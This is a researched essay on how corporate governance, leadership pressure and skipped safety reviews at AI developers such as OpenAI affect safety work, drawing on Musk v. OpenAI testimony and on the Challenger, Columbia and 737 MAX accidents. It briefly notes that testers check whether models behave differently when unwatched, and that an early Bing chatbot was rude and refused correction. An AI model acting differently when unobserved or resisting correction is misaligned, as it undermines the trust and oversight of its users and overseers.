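# How executive interference, leadership turnover and weak internal governance affect safety and capability work at AI developers

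## Who decides at an AI developer, and what the evidence consists of

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their technical staff do both capability work and safety work. Capability work is the research, engineering and training meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is the research, testing and controls meant to keep models from causing serious harm. Sometimes the same people do both, and both use the same computers.

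A handful of people at the top of each company decide how much safety and capability work gets done. Most developers have written rules on who may approve a release, but the companies set these rules themselves, and the people bound by the rules can often change them. Both kinds of work therefore depend a good deal on who those people are and whether anyone inside the company can tell them no.

### From the decision to train to the release

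A new model begins with a request for computing power. Researchers train small models, measure how performance rises with size and data, and use the trend to argue that a large training run would be worthwhile. The head of research normally picks the design. The chief executive decides whether to commit the chips, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of them for months. The board of directors gets involved only when the plan needs new financing or a very large data-centre contract. Hardly anyone apart from the chief executive can stop the project at this point. The company may have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, but such policies mostly apply once there is a model to test.

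Researchers and engineers run the training. They first train the model on a huge body of text and other data, then on worked examples and graded attempts until it follows instructions and solves problems. Some of the safety work also happens during training. J. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that the company's safeguards include training the model to answer in the right way and monitoring how people use it after release, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. A research lead can halt a run that is going wrong technically, but halting one because it looks dangerous probably requires an executive in practice, because idle chips are very expensive.

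Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff often start using a model on the company's own code and experiments well before the public hears of it. Research managers tend to decide when this happens. It is the least strictly controlled step between development and release, because a review that starts only when somebody proposes a public release doesn't cover internal use.

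Meanwhile, the safety team tests the model. Testers try to get it to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, for example, and they check whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unwatched. The team chooses the tests and writes up the results, but it seldom decides how much time it has. That depends on the launch date, which product managers and the chief executive set, often with a rival's launch date in mind.

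Deployment review is the next stage, an internal check that a model must pass before release. At OpenAI in 2023, the deployment safety board was responsible for it. Reviewers can approve a model, ask for more tests or attach conditions. Formally, they can also delay the launch by refusing approval, but whether a refusal holds depends on who can overrule it. A chief executive may have that power, or may appoint reviewers who will not refuse. The board of directors can overrule the chief executive, but its most reliable means is dismissal, which is too drastic a step for delaying a product by two weeks.

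After release, a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall the model.

### When a leader's decision counts as interference

Executive interference is a leader overriding, bypassing or distorting a technical or safety decision that the organisation's own rules give to someone else. Take a chief executive who tells colleagues that a new model needs no deployment review when the rules require one. (Former colleagues of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have accused him of misleading them about safety processes.)

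Under this definition, whether a chief executive has interfered depends on whether the company's rules gave the decision to someone else. A chief executive who ranks one project above another, moves chips from research to a product or sets an aggressive launch date is managing, perhaps badly, because those decisions are the chief executive's to make. Blocking a launch is interference if the rules left that decision to someone else, even if blocking it was the cautious choice. One awkward consequence is that a chief executive cannot interfere at a company that never wrote such rules. The lack of rules belongs under weak governance.

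An executive's bad temper is not interference either. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the court that in February 2018 he challenged Musk in front of the whole staff over a plan to race towards AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He said Musk snapped and called him a jackass. KTVU reported that under cross-examination Achiam agreed that good managers can push hard enough to make people angry. Achiam was not in charge of a decision that Musk could override. Any harm from such a scene would come from other people learning to keep quiet, which is very hard to detect from outside. In this case colleagues supported Achiam, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass.

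Leadership turnover is the departure, dismissal or reassignment of the people who run a company, a research programme or a safety team. One example is the departure of Musk, a co-founder and major early donor, who called the 2018 meeting to announce that he was leaving to pursue AI at Tesla, his car company. Turnover is not always unwelcome, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remembered feeling relief and some sadness when Musk left. It can also be reversed quickly. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

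Internal governance is the set of rules, bodies and reporting lines that determine who in an organisation may approve, stop or inspect its work. It is weak when these are missing, when leaders can ignore them without consequence, or when members of the bodies lack the facts they need. Shivon Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020 while working at Musk's company Neuralink. Brockman testified that she had told him her relationship with Musk was platonic, and that he learned from news reports that Musk was the father of her twins. Some directors then wanted to remove her from the board, but he and Altman talked them out of it. If his account is right, the board spent part of her tenure judging her conflict of interest without knowing that she had children with Musk.

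Whether executive interference, turnover or weak governance does harm depends on how it affects the work. For safety work, the main concern is quality, meaning whether tests find the problems that exist and whether somebody acts on them. Headcount is a poor measure of this. Kolter put the number of people working on safety at OpenAI at about 200, which indicates effort but not whether those people can delay a launch. For capability work, the main concern is speed, or how long it takes to get from one model to a clearly better one. Release dates measure speed badly because a company can use a model internally while holding it back from the public. Leaders also affect the direction of both kinds of work by choosing which problems their staff work on.

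Safety and capability work can be affected differently. Cutting two weeks from testing harms safety without slowing capability work, and may even bring the product out sooner. A fight over who runs the company can slow both, because nobody approves chip purchases or tests and many staff are considering job offers. Losing a safety team can also harm capability, since the methods that make a model behave well also make it useful. Researchers can also work just as fast but be moved to a different goal, such as from AGI to cars. Brockman testified that he disliked Musk's idea of moving OpenAI into Tesla partly because Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, might absorb the AGI project.

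### Musk v. OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about decisions at OpenAI comes from one lawsuit. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his allegation that they "stole a charity" to which he had given $38 million and enriched themselves by adding a for-profit arm. He also accused Microsoft, a large investor, of aiding and abetting them, and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Musk's lawyers set out to show that Altman could not be trusted with OpenAI's mission, which made the trial a source on safety reviews even though none of the claims concerned them.

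Over three weeks in April and May 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Zilis, Kolter and Achiam. It also heard from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist; Mira Murati, its former technology chief; Bret Taylor, who chairs its board; Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive; and law professors whom OpenAI called as experts. Some testimony came as video of earlier depositions, which the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors to treat like live testimony. The lawyers also submitted as evidence hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, and Brockman's private diaries.

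On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and OpenAI had argued that he could not claim for harm before August 2021, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language case note that cites the court docket, jurors first had to decide whether the time limit blocked the claim of breach of charitable trust, then whether it blocked the claim of unjust enrichment. They answered yes to both and, under the verdict form's instructions, had to stop there. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) also reports that the jury did not rule on the merits.

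The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the decision, adopting the jury's verdict in an order of 20 May. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

Musk said at once that he would appeal, but he had not filed a notice of appeal by 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq's account of the docket. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only that he intended to appeal, despite its headline. His antitrust and competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, and a party cannot normally appeal one part of a case while the rest continues. On 19 May his side therefore asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims,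 which the judge had not entered by 10 August, according to Mondaq. The notice of appeal reported in July was xAI's, in a separate suit over trade secrets, as Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. The court has also appointed a mediator for the whole case. Mediation is confidential, so a settlement could end the dispute without any court ruling on what happened inside OpenAI.

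The jury therefore decided a question of dates, finding that Musk had known of the conduct in question as early as 2021. When Gonzalez Rogers spoke of "a substantial amount of evidence", she meant evidence for that finding. The finding doesn't establish whether the conduct was wrong, and a juror could have reached it while believing everything Altman's critics said or none of it. Even a verdict on the merits would have settled whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, not whether its chief executive misled a colleague about a safety review.

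The testimony is uneven, so readers have to weigh it. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they knowingly lie, and the other side gets to question them, but these witnesses also had a lot to gain. Musk owns a competitor, his lawyer put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, and Achiam said his own stake was worth more than $50 million. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that OpenAI has done business with companies in which Altman holds a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

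Admissions that hurt the speaker are the most credible evidence. Musk conceded that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem. Documents written at the time of the events are the next most credible, because nobody wrote them with the trial in mind, although lawyers chose which pages the jury saw. Brockman's 2017 diary entry about what might take him to a billion dollars is better evidence of what he was thinking then than anything he said about it nine years later.

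Recollections of a conversation are weaker evidence. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the 2018 meeting that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most. Achiam also remembered a plan to race. The two accounts support each other, but both men hold large stakes in the company that Musk was suing.

The phrase "toxic culture of lying" entered the trial in a question from Musk's lawyer, who attributed it to Tasha McCauley, a former director. Altman replied that he was not aware of it in those words. A lawyer's question is not evidence, as the judge reminded the jury. Sutskever, by contrast, testified in person that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of misunderstandings.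 Murati and Helen Toner, another former director, also gave testimony that Musk's lawyers used against Altman. Several critics are better evidence than one, but Sutskever had been supplying the directors with material, so these accounts are not independent. Kolter said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board in August 2024 and has no first-hand knowledge of the year the others were describing.

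### Evidence from outside the courtroom

Company reports include safety frameworks, the test results that developers publish with new models, and accounts of incidents. Developers know more than anyone else about their own work, and publishing a false figure can get them into trouble with investors or regulators. Leaving something out is much less risky. Company reports are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer ran a particular test, but poor evidence that it ran enough tests or that executives didn't cut the testing time short.

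Employees who leave sometimes publish essays explaining why. Their accounts are somewhat more credible because they sign their names to what they saw, often at some personal sacrifice. But contented people rarely write such essays, some leavers have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and others have a new employer or venture whose interests may affect what they write. An essay is most useful when it describes a particular decision its author took part in, and least useful as evidence of the chief executive's motives.

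Where other evidence is missing, accounts rely on anonymous press sources, who usually withhold their names because they fear for their jobs. Readers don't know these sources' motives, though the reporter may. A story that rests on documents, or on several people who did not hear it from one another, deserves more trust than one that rests on "a person familiar with the matter". Small errors occur even where everything is public. RTÉ and CBS News put the damages that Musk wanted at about $150 billion, while The Decoder put them at up to $134 billion.

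Analogies from spaceflight, aviation and nuclear weapons programmes are useful because the outcomes are known and investigators or historians have often examined the records. An accident inquiry can trace a decision from an engineer's memo to a wreck, which nobody can yet do for an AI catastrophe. The mechanisms carry over, such as a deadline weakening a safety rule, but only evidence about AI developers can show how often they operate there.

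### What else could explain the same events

Competition is the most obvious alternative to explaining a decision by the chief executive's influence. If a chief executive orders an early launch after a competitor's announcement, someone else in the same job might well have done so too. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, and Musk argued in emails from around the time he left that only Tesla could be a counterweight to Google. It is therefore useful to compare a company's decisions with what other developers did under the same pressure.

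Financial incentives affect everyone at an AI developer. Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money the work required, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all moving towards selling shares to the public. A researcher who leaves a month after a reorganisation may have left because of it, or because a rival offered much higher pay.

Chip supply is easy to overlook. Brockman said OpenAI realised in 2017 that computing power was what it most needed, and a shortage of it has shaped the company's choices ever since. When a safety team gets fewer chips than the company's leaders promised, the chief executive may have broken his word, or the company may have had fewer chips than it planned. One way to tell is to check whether the capability teams took the same cut.

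People leak what helps their side, which distorts the record before anyone analyses it. In one email, Musk asked an ally to stay active inside OpenAI and "keep info flowing", and Gold and Delouya reported that Zilis's testimony showed how she served as a conduit to him after he left. The lawsuit then forced the release of hundreds of pages from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have faced no comparable trial over how their leaders handle safety, so a simple count of known failures would put OpenAI at the top whether or not it is the worst run.

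## How pressure from the top wore down safety checks in spaceflight and aviation

The official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners describe managers who, under pressure to keep to a schedule, accepted risks that engineers had objected to. The accounts are similar enough to suggest a common mechanism.

### How a safety standard gives way

The pressure starts when senior people set a deadline, usually for reasons that have little to do with the aircraft or spacecraft, such as a customer, a budget or a rival. They don't have to tell anyone to cut corners, because once there is a deadline, anyone who wants more time has to justify it.

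A warning can be ambiguous, as when a part comes back scorched but did its job. Engineers can then say that they are worried but not how likely a disaster is. An unmistakable failure, such as a wing snapping in a test, is in some ways less dangerous because it leaves no dispute that there is a problem.

Normally, whoever wants to launch has to show that it is safe, but under a deadline, managers start asking the people who object to show that it is unsafe. When the evidence is thin, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. The managers launch and call it an exception. The launch probably succeeds, since even quite reckless launches usually do, and managers use that success to justify the next exception. After a few such launches, people stop calling them exceptions and judge the next warning against the looser standard.

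In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the first shuttle disaster, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. Only an outsider sees these departures as deviance, because the people inside did the analysis, filled in the forms and got the signatures, and so believe they are following the rules. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. For example, a concern that fills eighteen pages at one level may be reduced to a single page by the time it reaches the top.

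Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the process in 1997 as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload manageable. Both tend to move the organisation towards an accident. People can see the accounts and feel their own tiredness every day, but they usually can't see how close an accident is, so the organisation drifts towards one without anybody choosing to. Safety campaigns counter this drift only for as long as someone keeps them up.

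Vaughan mainly explains why people fail to notice safety checks weakening, and Rasmussen explains what pushes people to weaken them. In Rasmussen's model, a chief executive can do a great deal of harm by setting a deadline or trimming a budget, without interfering in any safety decision.

### Challenger

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that one early plan was for a mission a week, and that in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, which already strained its staff and equipment, and scheduled 15 for 1986. Many contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more.

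The fault was in the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Nobody expected the gas to touch the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol and NASA then calculated that the gas would burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone, so they judged it safe to fly. The flights continued even after April 1985, when a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, although a newer model had predicted a maximum of 0.070.

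After that flight, NASA put a formal block on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, could both impose and waive the block, and he waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him knew about neither the block nor the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

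On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had got past them than on any other flight. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the manager who would have to sign for the boosters, said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under this rule they might not fly until April.

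Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol team took about 30. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend a launch, and Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. to give the recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people aboard.

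Lund's testimony describes how the burden of proof shifted. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol couldn't. He said it took him several days to notice the shift. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but the Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior NASA officials with authority over the launch, never heard about the argument.

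Weak governance describes the Challenger launch decision better than executive interference does. One man could both impose and waive a safety block, and he did not have to tell his superiors when he did. Marshall's managers pushed until Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, but did not overrule Thiokol themselves. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the Commission that management had the right to hear the engineers and then decide.

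### What 24 safe flights can show

Mulloy defended the existing launch rules partly by pointing out that the shuttle had flown successfully with them 24 times. If each flight independently carried a 2% risk of losing the vehicle, the chance of 24 straight successes would be 0.98^24, or about 62%. A programme that dangerous would more likely than not reach its 25th launch without a loss. The 2% figure is realistic, since NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, or 1.8%.

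People inside NASA disagreed by much more than that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were. Someone who at first thought the two figures equally likely would therefore still give the engineers a 44% chance of being right after all 24 flights. Being 95% confident that the risk was below 2% would take 149 flights without a loss, which is more than 16 years of flying at the 1985 rate.

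The formula also leaves out useful evidence, because it counts only whether the vehicle came back. On one earlier flight, the worst burning went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The burned rings were likewise evidence of danger, even though every crew had come home.

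The risk also varied between flights. The Presidential Commission put Challenger's joint temperature at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the record of earlier flights was even less relevant than the arithmetic suggests. An AI developer that shortens the testing of several models without an incident is in much the same position, having learned little more than that the risk isn't enormous.

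### Columbia

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven as the shuttle returned to Earth. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and broken the edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the original design rules had forbidden the tank to shed debris. NASA had required the shuttle's heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. Debris damaged the shield on the first flight in 1981, and technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

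Over two decades, NASA staff came to regard foam breaking off the shuttle's external tank as a maintenance problem. During the Challenger inquiry, shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich had cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

In October 2002 a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off a space shuttle's external tank and dented part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The programme's managers declined, even though NASA had logged every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November, and then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned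 return.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked the decision to keep flying despite foam loss to "intense schedule pressure" from what it called an artificial requirement to deliver Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by a date in February 2004. Grounding the fleet would have put that date at risk. It is hard to establish how much the deadline mattered, because the Board also thought that managers had become conditioned over the years not to see foam as a danger, and they might have made the same decision without a deadline.

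The day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked a launch manager, Wayne Hale, about getting military pictures of the left wing in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's text, as published by Spaceflight Now, this was the first of three requests, and there were at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. NASA never got the pictures, and without them the engineers could hardly show that the wing was damaged. Senior managers believed that foam couldn't seriously hurt the shuttle, and that nobody could do anything for the crew if it had. The Board disagreed on the second point and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

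*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in the Board's report on the history behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Columbia is therefore not independent confirmation of her theory, though it is often cited as confirmation. The foam counts and the slipped due date are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's theory.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

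Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that congressional investigators found Boeing had cut costs and rushed to compete with the new A320neo from Airbus, its main rival.

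The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checks on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice nearly universal in manufacturing. It spares the FAA from hiring thousands of specialists, but the people doing the checks depend on the company that wants the certificate for their salaries and promotions.

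The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey on undue pressure. Roughly four in ten of the employees who answered said they had experienced it, and nearly three in ten feared consequences if they reported it. The survey measured employees' perceptions, so it can't show whether the pressure led any of them to approve something unsafe.

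Investigators also found that Boeing had withheld unfavourable information. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four, according to Business Jet Traveler. The rules did not oblige Boeing to tell the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". This is closer to executive interference than anything in the shuttle cases, although if the managers had the formal authority to overrule their staff, it was only a bad use of that authority.

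The gradual part of the mechanism, in which people get used to warning signs, fits the 737 MAX poorly. The aircraft entered service in 2017 and first crashed the following year, so people had little time to do so. Commercial pressure, withheld information and a conflict of interest explain most of what went wrong. The mechanism fits best after the first crash, when the MAX kept flying for almost five months because nobody had convinced the regulator that it should be grounded.

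The committee's account also deserves more caution than the shuttle reports because the Democratic majority's staff prepared it (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Even so, the staff concluded that no single failure or mismanaged event caused the crashes (quoted in Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020).

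### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those volunteers rated that outcome as more predictable than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Accident inquiries are very prone to hindsight bias. Investigators start from the accident and look back for warnings, and in a large engineering programme they will always find some. The same records also contain worried memos about parts that never failed. NASA's history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, sums up the Challenger verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Hindsight clearly affected some of the testimony behind that verdict. After seven people had died, the launch director assured the Commission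 that he would have stopped the launch had he known of the 53°F recommendation.

When managers considered temperature the night before the Challenger launch, they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Presidential Commission also included the undamaged flights and found damage in the main booster joints on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

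Part of the apparent effect of cold might have come from a change in how NASA checked the joints for leaks. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure used in the check, and engineers suspected that the stronger blast was making holes in the protective putty and letting hot gas through. All four cold flights were among the 15 flown after the change. All four had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 90 tries. Anyone who did this calculation in January 1986 should have been alarmed, though not certain, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol did it.

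The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that people wrote down their warnings in advance. In January 1978 John Miller, a branch chief at Marshall, sent a memo calling proper sealing of the joints mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" The engineers also gave their 53°F limit the evening before the launch. Thiokol's managers would have been wrong to make the engineers prove that the launch was unsafe even if Challenger had landed safely.

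Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found that standards had slipped there too. The certification rule had originally required test engines to run for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. When turbine blades cracked, officials settled for a limit equal to the running time at which they had first found cracks, and then stopped counting a crack as a failure. The engines are only a partial check for bias, but they show that the Commission didn't find slipping standards merely by looking at the part that failed. They also show that standards slip much more often than disasters happen, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe every time will usually be wrong.

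The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nearly faulted NASA for failing to notice that five of the seven known losses of foam from the crucial spot had happened on Columbia's flights. It then realised that Columbia had carried the right camera more often than most other shuttles, so people had seen more of its foam losses.

### Are such accidents avoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people manage them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact. If he is right, replacing a reckless executive with a careful one makes accidents in these systems rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

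A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems. These "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work all day with remarkably few disasters. Their staff treat small errors as warnings, practise for emergencies and let whoever knows most make the decision. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt a landing, whereas Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued against launching Challenger, had no power to stop the launch. The board that investigated the Columbia accident drew on this research when it recommended changes at NASA.

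Neither theory is easy to test. A follower of Perrow can say of any safe organisation that its accident hasn't happened yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, but the shuttle also had a good record for 24 flights before Challenger. The records of aircraft carriers and airlines are stronger evidence because they cover many more flights, including thousands of carrier landings. Deaths per passenger in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Manufacturers' employees did some of the FAA's checking throughout those years, so the arrangement can't be enough by itself to cause crashes. Aviation shows that an industry under constant commercial pressure can become safer for decades, at least when it has enough flights to learn from small failures.

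Perrow didn't regard Challenger as one of his normal accidents, because engineers had foreseen the failure and managers had overridden them. He thought Vaughan's emphasis on culture hid a plain use of power. The remedy depends on which reading is right. If managers sincerely believed the O-rings were safe, they needed better information and someone to challenge their assumptions, but if they gave way to a customer, the engineers needed a veto. Lund's testimony supports Vaughan, since he said he hadn't noticed his own standard changing. The instruction he was given to think like a manager instead of an engineer supports Perrow. Both causes probably contributed in the same half-hour, so an organisation that fixed only one would still be exposed to the other.

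### When nobody has measured the limit

The engineers in these cases could argue about physical quantities, such as a temperature, the depth of burned rubber or a pilot's reaction time. AI developers often have nothing comparable. No law of physics sets the test score at which a model becomes able to help someone build a weapon, and two competent testers can disagree about whether the same result is alarming. A critic might fairly say that the idea of normalisation of deviance doesn't apply where there was never a firm standard.

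The shuttle's temperature limits were less certain than they now look. The 53°F figure was only the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground with the joints as cold as 40°F, and nobody knew at what temperature the seals would fail. When managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy had test results in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device and not a real joint. Boisjoly's position was similar to that of an AI tester who has a worrying result but no agreed threshold, and he lost the argument partly for that reason.

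Drift is probably easier without a measured limit, because the accident boundary, in Rasmussen's terms, is even harder to see. Many AI developers' closest equivalent to a standard is a threshold in a safety framework that the company wrote and can revise. A revision isn't necessarily drift, because it can reflect new evidence. Thiokol, for example, later found in tests that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing instead of 0.095. A revision is more suspicious when a company loosens a threshold just as a model is about to fail it, particularly if the people who want the release also write the new threshold.

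A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety in AI than it was at NASA. The shuttle flew with largely the same booster design each time, whereas a new AI model can do things its predecessor couldn't, and earlier releases didn't test those new abilities.

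## How chief executives have shortened or bypassed safety review of AI models

A chief executive who wants a model out sooner can release it without a safety review, give reviewers less time, or change a product already in use, which may not require a review. Critics accuse OpenAI's leaders of skipping some reviews and rushing others. The clearest cases of unreviewed changes to a live product come from Musk's xAI. The chief executive's personal involvement varies widely between cases.

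### Skipping the review at OpenAI

OpenAI's deployment safety board was a joint body with Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in products such as the Bing search engine. The board had to approve a powerful new model before its release. It is less clear how much an approved model could change before it needed approval again.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of Bing in India, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Microsoft did not have the joint board's approval. An independent director of OpenAI heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, confirmed under oath that the test came before the review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the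 microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to get used to following its process before the models became more dangerous.

Microsoft told the New York Times in 2024 that the Indian test had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. The skipped review is therefore about as well established as any claim in this dispute. But Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint against Altman is that he didn't disclose it. Nobody has documented serious harm, though in November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot, then called Sydney, was rude and wouldn't accept correction. A review might have caught this behaviour, which Microsoft had to curb after the public launch in February 2023.

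Altman is also accused of telling the directors that reviews had taken place when they had not. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, recounts that in winter 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley has given a similar account. It isn't clear whether OpenAI released the other two without approval or was still waiting for it. If it was waiting, nobody skipped a review, but the false statement to the directors was still serious, because directors who believe a review has happened have no reason to ask for one.

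The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, comes closest to executive interference. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati was describing a conversation she took part in. She now runs a competing company, though she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023.

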